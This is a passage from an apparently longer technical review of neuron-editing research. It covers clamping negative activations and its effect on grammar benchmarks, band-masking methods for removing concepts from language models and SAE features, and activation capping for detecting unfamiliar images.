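Clamping 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and clamping 5% doubled Qwen's. This makes any fall in a grammar score hard to interpret, since a model that predicts text less well will probably be worse at most things. Kong and colleagues therefore used two controls.

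One control clamps the same number of randomly chosen neurons, over ten trials, to test whether any 1% of neurons would have the same effect. The other, the perplexity-matched control, clamps the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the model's perplexity matches its level after the Wasserstein clamp. The two edited models are then equally bad at predicting WikiText-2 on average. If one is much worse at grammar, general damage of the kind that perplexity measures can't explain the difference.

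Matching required about 50% of the neurons in each layer of Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For Llama, the paper gives both 35% and 40%, and the benchmark runs used 40%. Removing the negative side of a single low-scoring neuron evidently does very little damage.

The two models are matched only on one average over one body of text, so they can still fail on different words. The comparison also sets a small group of neurons from one end of the ranking against a very large group from the other end, so the groups differ in size as well as in kind.

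### Grammar scores against everything else

Both grammar tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 broad categories of grammar. TSE has around 350,000 pairs but covers only three kinds of dependency: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

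The last column of the table is the average of the individual scores that Kong and colleagues report for eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| | 1% Wasserstein | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| | perplexity-matched | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
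| | 1% random | 81.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | none | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| | 1% Wasserstein | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| | perplexity-matched | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| | 1% random | 83.2 | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | none | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| | 1% Wasserstein | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| | perplexity-matched | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| | 1% random | 82.4 | 84.7 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the two edits mainly harm different tests. The Wasserstein clamp severely harms performance on TSE and lowers scores on the other tests by 4 points in Llama and 1 in Mistral. The perplexity-matched clamp slightly improves TSE but lowers the other scores by 11 points in Llama and 8 in Mistral. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama falls from 81.1 to 76.2 under the Wasserstein clamp and to 60.4 under the perplexity-matched clamp. TruthfulQA is the exception, because the Wasserstein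 clamp harms it more in all three models.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is much more informative than a single drop in a grammar score. If grammar tests were simply the most fragile, the matched clamp would have damaged them too. Nor is the Wasserstein clamp simply the harsher edit, because it would then have done more harm on the science questions as well.

Qwen doesn't show the pattern. Its grammar scores fall further under the Wasserstein clamp than under the matched one, by 0.7 points on BLiMP and 3.8 on TSE. But its average on the other tests also falls slightly further, and the Wasserstein clamp does more harm on four of those eight tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the models vary and show that the dissociation holds on average across all three, but nearly all of that average effect comes from Llama and Mistral. Clamping 1% may have been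 too mild an edit for Qwen, since it took 5% to double its perplexity, and a heavier clamp might show a clearer contrast.

"Grammar" is also too broad a term for what the clamp damaged. Llama loses 85% of its above-chance accuracy on TSE but only 12% on BLiMP, which also tests subject–verb agreement. If the clamp had damaged agreement in general, BLiMP accuracy should have fallen more. It more likely damaged the model's handling of particular constructions that make up a large share of TSE and a small share of BLiMP.

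In a word-by-word comparison in Llama, the Wasserstein clamp made determiners (such as "the"), punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict than the matched control did, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This is partly because the two edited models have equal perplexity, and therefore equal average loss, so a model that does worse on some words must do better on others. Nouns may well have become harder to predict under both edits, just not by more under the Wasserstein clamp.

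### Early layers and early training

To see how the clamp might do this, Kong and colleagues looked at one neuron in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B and found the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most, relative to how similar their inputs were. Most of the tokens were function words. In eight of the ten pairs, both tokens had negative pre-activations, one much more negative than the other. Another neuron in the layer separated "and" from other tokens, a third picked out past-tense verbs, and a fourth picked out determiners.

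Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first, and were most common in the second. They were much rarer in Llama, where most of the separated pairs had one value on each side of zero. Even so, clamping a single Llama layer tended to reduce accuracy on both grammar tests more if the layer had more pairs with two negative values. These pairs were most common, and the accuracy losses largest, in the earliest layers. Clamping groups of four layers caused small losses that added up across the depth of the model.

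The researchers treat the link with doubly negative pairs as only suggestive. Their clamp sets negative gate values to zero, so −0.5 and −4 become identical, while −0.5 and 3 become 0 and 3 and remain different. Layers with many doubly negative pairs were therefore bound to be more affected by this particular edit.

Another problem with mapping difficulty is that it uses values from before the activation function. GELU turns both −3 and −5 into nearly zero, so a Pythia neuron can have very different negative inputs for two tokens and still produce nearly the same output. This can also happen with SiLU, which turns both −0.5 and −2.5 into about −0.19. Some of the counted pairs may therefore have sent nearly the same signal to later layers even before the clamp. Measuring the separation after the activation function would show how many.

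The training results are more convincing. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Kong and colleagues could follow the neurons that ended up with the highest Wasserstein distances. Most of the increase in distance came within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. The researchers then clamped the same 5% of neurons at each checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B and found that the damage to BLiMP and TSE grew in step with the neurons' average distance. Some growth is inevitable, for the random and perplexity-matched controls as well, because a model that hasn't learned any grammar yet has none to lose. But the damage from the controls hardly tracked the distance at all.

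A network can learn grammar without negative activation values, since OPT models use ReLU and write grammatical English. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports a similar result for large positive values. Suppressing large positive gate values made trained SwiGLU models worse, but models trained from the start with a gate that fades at large values learned about as well as SwiGLU models. Clamping a trained model shows what that model came to rely on during training, but another model might have learned to do the same job differently.

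### Zeroing the positives and flipping the negatives

Kong and colleagues also tried three other changes to the activation function of the top Wasserstein neurons, and measured the effect on perplexity.

| Change to the neuron | −0.5 becomes | 2 becomes | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SiLU) | −0.19 | 1.76 | none |
| zero the negatives | 0 | 1.76 | about doubles at 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral |
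| use ReLU for the positives | −0.19 | 2 | very little |
| zero the positives | −0.19 | 0 | worse than zeroing the negatives |
| flip the sign of the negatives | +0.19 | 1.76 | from 6.50 to 2,277 at 2% of neurons |

Zeroing the positive outputs of Wasserstein neurons harmed overall prediction more than zeroing their negative outputs did, and more than zeroing the positive outputs of random neurons. The first difference is to be expected, since positive outputs can be much larger than negative ones.

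Flipping the sign raises perplexity to 2,277, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2,277 tokens each time. The flip keeps the size of every output, so it largely preserves the statistics that the model's normalisation steps depend on. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information, and that inverting it is worse than removing it.

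The conclusion is fair, but the number is a poor guide to how much information the negative side carries. The flip moves each output twice as far as zeroing does, from −0.19 to +0.19 instead of to 0. It also feeds later layers a false signal, which Li and Janson would class as spoofing, and the errors can multiply through 32 layers. The flip therefore measures how badly the model handles a false signal. The clamp is a better measure of how much the model relies on the negative side because it only deletes the signal, and its effect is far smaller.

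Image classifiers are also very sensitive to the signs of neuron outputs. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped the signs of a random 20% of outputs, and accuracy fell to chance. When they kept every sign correct but replaced the sizes with random noise, a residual network still classified 93–95% of images correctly. Plain feedforward networks with SiLU or GELU lost more than 30 points of accuracy in the same test, so size mattered too. The two tests were not evenly matched, because the noise test restored the correct signs at every layer, while errors from the flips could spread.

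None of the variants measures grammar after zeroing the positives, which is the measurement that would matter most here. The double dissociation compares two groups of neurons that both lost their negative side, so it shows that grammar depends more on Wasserstein neurons than on low-scoring ones, but not whether it depends more on a Wasserstein neuron's closed gates than on its open ones. If zeroing the positives also lowered TSE to 55%, the natural conclusion would be that the whole neuron serves grammar and that clamping either side is enough to break it.

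As a whole, these neurons seem to do more than grammar. Sawmya and colleagues pruned the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances in every MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B, setting most of their weights to zero. General reasoning and mathematics deteriorated much more than when they pruned random neurons. This would be consistent with the negative side handling function words and the positive side handling other things. But pruning changes a neuron's weights instead of part of its range, and it covered more kinds of neuron than the clamp did, so subtracting one study's effects from the other's wouldn't reliably show what the positive side does.

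### Other jobs that closed gates do

Neurons can have functions that have little to do with syntax while their gates are closed. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". On about 17% of tokens, its gate and linear values are both negative, which makes its activation positive. The strongest of these activations occur where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious connection with "again" when the gate is open. Clamping negative gate values would therefore remove the neuron's clearest function, which operates only while the gate is closed. They chose this neuron to demonstrate a tool, so the example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

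Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a much more general function. Suppose a neuron's output vector points roughly the same way as the weight vector that produces u. If its gate value is −1 and u is 2, the neuron adds about −0.54 times its output vector, which cancels a little of what it detected in the stream. Over thousands of neurons, this weakens what the previous layer has just written. In ten gated models, closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of this damping. The figure can exceed 100% because open gates can work in the opposite direction.

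To check the cause, they zeroed the closed-gate outputs of one whole MLP. Before the change, the outputs of consecutive layers partly opposed each other, with cosine similarities of −0.18 and −0.22 in two tests. Afterward, the similarities were −0.03 and +0.03. The damping also depends little on content. The next layer damped random directions almost as strongly as the previous layer's real output, and with one small exception, it didn't damp that output more when the output fit the context poorly.

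This suggests another reading of the perplexity-matched control. Kong and colleagues take the control's poor results on science and common-sense questions as a sign that those abilities are spread across the negative values of many ordinary neurons. But clamping 40% of the neurons in every layer of Llama probably also removes much of the damping, and the model may have failed those tests because each layer's output was too strong when it reached the next. Neither study measured damping under the matched clamp. If restoring the lost damping by some other means also restored the test scores, the control would no longer be evidence that ordinary neurons store knowledge in their negative values, though the collapse on TSE would still need explaining.

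## Does zeroing one band of values remove a concept with less damage than zeroing the whole unit?

Zeroing a band of values usually removes a concept about as thoroughly as zeroing the whole unit and does far less damage to a model's general ability to predict text. Whether it also does less damage to related concepts depends on the model and the dataset. In one test on GPT-2, it avoided 90% of the damage to related concepts, but in Gemma 2 it avoided almost none.

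Zeroing whole units often changes outputs unrelated to the target concept. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), zeroing 23 neurons linked to Van Gogh in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed the painter's style but also changed unrelated images, such as one of a realistic man. Zeroing 14 neurons linked to dogs didn't stop the model from drawing dogs.

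### How NeuronLens removes a concept

NeuronLens, a method by Haider and colleagues, requires texts with one label each. It removes one of the labelled concepts, such as sport, in four steps.

1. Run the model on the labelled texts and record every unit's activation at one layer, once per text.
2. Rank the units by their average absolute activation on the target concept, and select the top 50% (in BERT and GPT-2) or the top 30% (in Llama-3.2-3B).
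3. For each selected unit, set a band that extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of its mean activation on the target concept.
4. On new text, set a selected unit to zero if its value falls inside its own band, and leave it alone otherwise.

The units are coordinates of the hidden state. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 of them per token, so the method makes about 920 separate decisions at once, each based only on that coordinate's own value. In GPT-2 it makes 384.

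The edit acts at the penultimate layer, on the token where the model is about to give its label. Successfully removing sport therefore means only that the model stops answering "sport", and it may still contain all its information about sport.

### Accuracy on the target and on the other concepts

The baseline zeroes the same units at every value. A good edit reduces accuracy on the target concept and leaves accuracy on the other concepts unchanged. The table shows the fall in accuracy from each edit, where 0.1 is ten percentage points and a negative number is a slight gain. AG News has four news categories, Emotions has six emotions, and DBPedia has 14 encyclopedia topics.

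| Model and dataset | Target, whole units | Target, band | Other concepts, whole units | Other concepts, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 0.271 | 0.261 | −0.012 | −0.013 |
| BERT, Emotions | 0.291 | 0.279 | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| BERT, DBPedia | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
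| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Emotions | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

The two edits reduce target accuracy by almost the same amount in every row, so the differences in the last two columns aren't due to the band edit failing to remove the target.

The band edit works best in GPT-2. On DBPedia, it lowers accuracy on the other 13 topics by 1.5 points, compared with 15.4 for whole-unit ablation. Neither edit removes much of the target concept in BERT, which still classifies nearly all DBPedia targets correctly after either one, though its confidence in the right label falls by more than 0.7. The band edit's advantage in BERT also appears only in confidence. On Emotions, confidence on the other concepts falls by 0.07 under the band edit and 0.27 under whole-unit ablation.

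In Llama, the band edit does less damage than whole-unit ablation, but it's hard to call it selective. Accuracy on the other AG News categories falls from 1.00 to 0.52 with the band edit and to 0.34 with whole-unit ablation, not far above the 0.25 that guessing would give. The starting accuracy is 1.00 because the researchers kept only texts that the model had classified correctly.

The band edit also failed in some cases that are not visible in the averages. When the target in GPT-2 was science and technology news, the band edit lowered accuracy on the other three categories by 8.0 points, while whole-unit ablation lowered it by only 2.4. The model's average confidence in the right label for those categories fell by 0.51 under the band edit and by 0.04 under whole-unit ablation. Zeroing only some units may have produced a hidden state that resembled evidence for a wrong label, an effect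 Li and Janson call spoofing.

On two datasets of positive and negative reviews, zeroing only the band made little difference. In Llama, zeroing the whole unit caused losses of 27 to 52 points on the opposite sentiment, and using the band reduced those losses by only one or two points.

### How much of another concept falls inside the band

The same method works much better in GPT-2 than in Llama, probably because different concepts' values overlap more in Llama. A band that holds nearly all of the target concept's values also includes most values of any concept whose values are close to the target's.

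Suppose a unit's activations for two concepts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The share of the second concept's values that fall inside the first concept's band is

Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table gives the pairwise AUROC, where 0.5 means no separation.

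| Distance between means | Other concept's values inside the band | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 1 standard deviation | 93% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.998 |

Even a unit that separates two concepts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, is therefore a poor place for a band edit.

If the concepts were typically 1 standard deviation apart in Llama, a band edit for sports would zero about 910 of the roughly 920 selected units on a sports story and about 860 on a business story. Whole-unit ablation would zero all of them on both. The two edits would be nearly the same on business stories, so they would probably do similar damage there. At 2 standard deviations, the band edit would still zero about 640 units on a business story.

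Llama's measured overlap is in this region. Two bell curves of equal width that share 25% of their area have means 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the band catches 58% of the other concept's values. In Llama, 82% of the AG News pairs overlapped by more than 25%. (The match is rough, because Haider and colleagues calculated overlap from AUROC and not from shared area.)

If overlap is the explanation, the band edit should help most on datasets where fewer pairs overlap. The next table compares overlap with the band edit's benefit. The last column, calculated from the accuracy results above, shows the share of whole-unit ablation's damage to other concepts that the band edit avoided.

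| Model and dataset | Pairs that overlap by less than 25% | Damage to other concepts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 67% | 90% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 57% |
| Llama, DBPedia | 27% | 27% |
| Llama, AG News | 18% | 27% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 15% |

Within each model, datasets with fewer overlapping pairs gain more, as expected, although there are only three datasets. Overlap can't fully explain the gains, because Llama on DBPedia has slightly fewer overlapping pairs than GPT-2 on AG News but gains much less. GPT-2's fine-tuning on these labels may also matter.

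*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found heavy overlap even along directions that researchers had chosen to represent particular concepts. On an image dataset, at the best layer, only about 40% of activations on tokens that contained a concept exceeded the 98th percentile of activations on tokens that didn't, so no single cutoff could separate the two groups. A single coordinate would probably do worse, because nobody chose it for its ability to separate concepts.

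### Pronouns, brackets and verbs

Haider and colleagues also tested Llama on predicting particular next words and symbols, including "she", "they", "does", question marks and opening brackets. They collected 500 examples of each from ordinary text, used 400 to rank the units and set the bands, and tested on the other 100. They edited 20% of the units.

Averaged over the 16 tests, whole-unit ablation and the band edit each reduced target accuracy by 0.70. Accuracy on the other words in the same group fell by 0.29 under whole-unit ablation and by 0.07 under the band edit. For "they", the band edit reduced accuracy more on the target (0.61 against 0.50) and much less on the other pronouns (0.09 against 0.40).

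This result is far better than the same model's result on news stories, probably partly because of how the units were chosen. For these tests, the researchers ranked units by how much their average activation differed between concepts, instead of by how large it was. This ranking favours units whose activations for different concepts lie further apart, where a band can target one concept selectively.

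Choosing better units also reduces the damage from zeroing them completely. On the pronoun tests, whole-unit ablation raised perplexity by 8.9 when the researchers selected the units with the largest activations, and by 2.0 when they selected the units that differed most between concepts. The second selection method also did less damage to the other pronouns (0.24 against 0.35), though its effect on the target was slightly smaller. Some of the damage in the main tests therefore comes from poor unit selection, and better selection could avoid it without using bands.

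### Damage to ordinary text

The band edit's largest and most consistent advantage is in perplexity. Before any edit, Llama had a perplexity of 7.0 and scored 0.53 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Dataset used to set the edit | Perplexity, whole units | Perplexity, band | MMLU, whole units | MMLU, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 12.8 | 8.0 | 0.510 | 0.533 |
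| Emotions | 11.6 | 8.1 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| DBPedia | 12.2 | 7.9 | 0.507 | 0.535 |

The band edit raises perplexity by about 1 point, and whole-unit ablation raises it by about 5. The MMLU differences are too small to mean much. The changes the paper reports for individual concepts are all multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with a 200-question test. On a test of that size, a difference of 0.02 is about four questions.

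A band edit can largely spare ordinary text while badly damaging related concepts, probably because the researchers set the bands from activations at one position, the end of a prompt that asks for a label. A business story in the same prompt puts the model in nearly the same state as a sports story. A random word in the middle of an article may not, and many of its activations would then fall outside the bands and stay unchanged. Counting how often the edit changes activations in each kind of text would test this explanation and show how much of the reduction in damage comes simply from making a smaller edit.

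### Wider bands, more units and other layers

Haider and colleagues ran a useful check in GPT-2 on AG News, keeping the units fixed and changing only the width of the band.

| Band, in standard deviations either side of the mean | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.945 |
| 1.2 | 0.730 | 0.934 |
| 2.4 | 0.613 | 0.931 |
| 3.0 | 0.597 | 0.923 |
| 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.880 |

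Widening the band up to about 2.4 standard deviations mostly lowers accuracy on the target concept. Widening it beyond 3 lowers accuracy only on the other concepts, because the band already contains nearly all of the target's values. This is good evidence that the values outside the band matter for the other concepts but hardly for the target. Target accuracy levels off at 0.60, much higher than the roughly 0.10 in the main GPT-2 test, so the sweep probably edited fewer units.

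As the researchers masked more of GPT-2's units, accuracy fell steeply after about 50% under whole-unit ablation but declined smoothly up to 100% under the band edit. The band edit therefore depends much less on choosing the right share of units. But the main GPT-2 tests masked 50% of units, about where the steep fall begins, and the band edit's advantage would have been smaller at a lower share.

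Results at other layers show this, and also how much the method depends on editing late layers. The researchers edited 20% of the units at each of GPT-2's 12 layers in turn, using the Emotions dataset. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the six emotions for five of those layers.

| Layer | Target, whole units | Other concepts, whole units | Target, band | Other concepts, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
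| 2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

At layer 6, the band edit damages the other emotions as much as the target. At layer 10, it damages both the target and the other emotions more than whole-unit ablation does. At layer 12, both edits are highly selective, and using the band edit instead of whole-unit ablation reduces damage to the other emotions only from 6.0 points to 4.5.

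Haider and colleagues chose the late layer because it gave the best balance. That is reasonable if the aim is to suppress a label, but it makes the results less informative about how the network represents concepts. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication remain before the model's output, and these can't treat a middle band of values as a separate code. The edit can still work there because each band acts as a crude detector. If a unit's value falls in the band typical of sport, the edit removes that unit's contribution to the answer.

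### Damping and mean replacement

The same bands work with milder rules than zeroing. In Llama, Haider and colleagues tried damping by a fixed factor, adaptive damping, and replacement with the unit's average activation on Wikipedia text. (The paper gives the fixed factor as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another.)

The table averages the paper's DBPedia results over all 14 topics. Its figures for zeroing differ slightly from the earlier ones because the paper's main results leave out the most extreme topics.

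| Edit | Fall in target accuracy | Fall in accuracy on other concepts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, whole units | 0.98 | 0.90 | 5.2 |
| Zeroing, band | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| Mean replacement, whole units | 0.94 | 0.63 | 7.9 |
| Mean replacement, band | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Damping, whole units | 0.71 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Damping, band | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive damping, band | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

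Editing the band works better than editing the whole unit under every replacement rule, so its advantage doesn't depend on zero being a disruptive replacement value. Replacing values with the mean damages the other topics less than replacing them with zero, but removes slightly less of the target.

Haider and colleagues consider adaptive damping the best method overall. It has the fewest side effects but removes less of the target, with target accuracy falling by only 0.24 for some topics. The fairest comparison is with ordinary damping inside the band, which removes about as much of the target but damages other topics slightly more.

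Mean replacement also shows that an edit can barely raise perplexity and still reduce accuracy on other categories. On AG News, replacing whole units with their means raised perplexity by about 22, while replacing only the values in the band raised it by 0.4. Accuracy on the other news categories fell nearly as much with the band version (0.33) as with the whole-unit version (0.38).

### Bands on sparse autoencoder features

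If each SAE feature tracked only one concept, zeroing a band of its values would have little advantage over zeroing the whole feature. Haider and colleagues tested this on two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, again using DBPedia. For each topic, they kept the features that were active on at least 10% of its texts and edited the 20% of these with the highest activations. This came to 81 features per topic in the smaller SAE and 59 in the larger.

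| SAE | Edit | Fall in accuracy on other topics | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | whole feature | 0.169 | 9.51 |
| | band | 0.140 | 0.96 |
| 65,000 features | whole feature | 0.175 | 6.20 |
| | band | 0.098 | 0.34 |

The two edits reduced target accuracy almost equally, by about 0.32 in the smaller SAE and 0.39 in the larger. Both leave a feature unchanged when it is at zero, so they can differ only when the feature is active at a value outside the band. Nearly all of the extra perplexity from zeroing the whole feature must therefore come from deleting those values, which suggests that these features often take quite different values on ordinary text than at the end of a DBPedia prompt.

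The researchers conclude that SAE features still mix related concepts, but the result would also fit a feature with one meaning that activates more strongly in some contexts than in others.

### Tests on Gemma and DeepSeek

The direct follow-ups come from overlapping groups of authors, so they extend the original result without independently replicating it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared band masking with whole-unit ablation in Gemma 2 2B and in an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They edited the hidden state just before the output head and used five datasets, including two that label individual words by part of speech or type of name.

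Band masking still raised perplexity much less than whole-unit ablation did. In Gemma's hidden state, the increase was between 0.7 and 2.3 with band masking, depending on the dataset, and between 11 and 24 with whole-unit ablation. The advantage for other concepts nearly disappeared. On DBPedia, they lost 0.189 under band masking and 0.194 under whole-unit ablation, and on AG News band masking was slightly worse (0.194 against 0.187). In DeepSeek's model, band masking harmed other concepts modestly less on most datasets, with a loss of 0.130 instead of 0.171 on AG News, for example.

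Band edits helped more on SAE features from the DeepSeek model. On AG News, whole-feature ablation did 0.301 damage to the other categories, while the band edit did 0.044 with the same effect on the target. Results were mixed on the Gemma SAEs, where the band edit did more damage than whole-feature ablation on some datasets.

Fereidouni and colleagues also scored how distinct each unit's activations were for different concepts, and averaged the scores for each model or SAE. Partial edits were more selective in models and SAEs with higher averages (correlation 0.77), which supports the overlap explanation. But whole-unit ablation was also more selective in these models and SAEs (correlation 0.66), so better separation helps even an edit that ignores ranges.

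### Comparing the target with its neighbours

NeuronLens sets its band using only the target concept. It never checks whether a value would be even more typical of something else. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that does, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For each activation x, it estimates how common that value is under every labelled concept and calculates

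π(x) = density of x under the target / sum of its densities under all concepts

If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, π(x) is the probability that the activation came from the target. APP multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x) if it is within the usual 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean.

Suppose a unit has a mean of 4 on sport and 2 on business, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

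| Activation | π for sport | After band masking | After APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, typical of sport | 0.88 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3, halfway | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2, typical of business | 0.12 | 0 | 1.76 |

The band runs from 1.5 to 6.5, so it zeroes all three values, including the one most typical of business. APP leaves that value almost unchanged.

Zeroing one band can do much less damage than zeroing the whole unit. The next table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, first for its own hidden state and then for a 65,000-feature SAE.

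| Units and dataset | Edit | Fall in target accuracy | Fall in accuracy on other concepts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, AG News | whole units | 0.284 | 0.187 | 16.9 |
| | band | 0.276 | 0.194 | 1.0 |
| | APP | 0.356 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| Hidden state, DBPedia | whole units | 0.364 | 0.194 | 10.9 |
| | band | 0.357 | 0.189 | 0.7 |
| | APP | 0.126 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| SAE features, DBPedia | whole features | 0.413 | 0.138 | 3.9 |
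| | band | 0.412 | 0.159 | 0.4 |
| | APP | 0.411 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

On AG News, APP removed more of the target than the band did and caused almost no loss elsewhere. On the SAE features, it removed the same amount with less than a tenth of the damage to other topics. On DBPedia in the hidden state, it removed only about a third as much of the target, so its side effects there were low partly because the edit was weaker.

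APP also edits every unit in the layer, while the other two methods edit 20% or 30% of them, and it needs labelled examples of everything it should protect. These studies all use datasets where each text or word has exactly one label from a short list, so a researcher can measure the neighbours' activations in advance. Open-ended text has no such list, so a researcher can't estimate the density of "everything else" by enumerating it.

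In a later study, *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with a single contrast between text that shows an unwanted behaviour and text that doesn't. They used the NeuronLens band to decide which coordinates a steering method should change at each step, and compared this with changing all coordinates and with changing a coordinate only when its value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour. They tested two models and two steering methods on reducing toxic text and on avoiding a named concept such as football.

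This comparison is stricter than the earlier ones because it sets the same limits on side effects for every method. The researchers made each method as strong as they could without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3%, then compared how much unwanted behaviour remained. The band beat changing all coordinates in only three of the eight settings, and the rule that compares both distributions beat the band in all eight. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, one steering method reduced toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5% on its own, to 3.8% with the band and to 1.3% with the comparison rule.

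The study steers coordinates instead of zeroing them, so it doesn't overturn the results from comparisons with whole-unit ablation. It does test whether the band identifies the right moments to intervene, and the band did poorly. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute this to the band also covering values that fit the desired behaviour equally well or better.

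## What happens when only the largest activations are clipped?

Clipping the largest activations can help an image classifier recognise when an image is unfamiliar, and it can disable many hidden triggers. But in some language models, zeroing four of the largest activations destroys the model's ability to predict text. The size of an activation alone doesn't show whether it is an anomaly or something the network needs.

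### Capping activations to expose unfamiliar images

An image classifier that knows 1,000 kinds of object will give one of those labels to a picture of anything else, often with high confidence. Researchers call the task of catching such pictures out-of-distribution detection. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, made it easier by capping every activation in the classifier's second-to-last layer at the same limit c. The limit is a high percentile of the activations on familiar images, usually the 90th. The capped activations then go through the last layer to give a raw score f_k for each class k, and the detector combines these into one number:

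S = log(exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … )

The detector labels an image unfamiliar if its S is below a cutoff, which is set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. The table shows results for ResNet-50, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images.

| Percentile of the cap | Limit c | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cap | none | 58.4% | 75.1% |
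| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.7% | 1.2% |

Capping only the top 1% of activations gives about half the improvement of the best cap and doesn't reduce accuracy. The best cap lowers accuracy by 1.3 points and is barely tail clipping, since it changes a tenth of the activations on ordinary images. Using the capped network only to accept or reject an image, and the original network to label it, avoids this loss.

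The cap works because the average activation is nearly the same for every unit on familiar images, whereas on unfamiliar images most units are lower and a few are very high. Suppose a class score is the sum of four activations. A familiar image with activations of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 2.0. An unfamiliar image with activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 scores 3.4, so it looks more familiar. Capping each activation at 1 lowers the unfamiliar image's score to 1.4, below the familiar image's score, which stays at 2.0.

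Sun, Guo and Li trace the high activations partly to batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values measured on the training images. If a unit's mean is much higher on unfamiliar images, subtracting the training mean leaves a large positive value. When they instead used statistics from a batch of unfamiliar images, the high activations disappeared. On one collection, this raised the AUROC for telling familiar and unfamiliar images apart from 0.90 to nearly 1.00, compared with 0.96 for capping. A real detector couldn't do this, because it would need to know in advance which images were unfamiliar. The mismatch in statistics can't be the whole explanation, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation also produced high activations, and capping helped there too.

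### Cutting the low end as well

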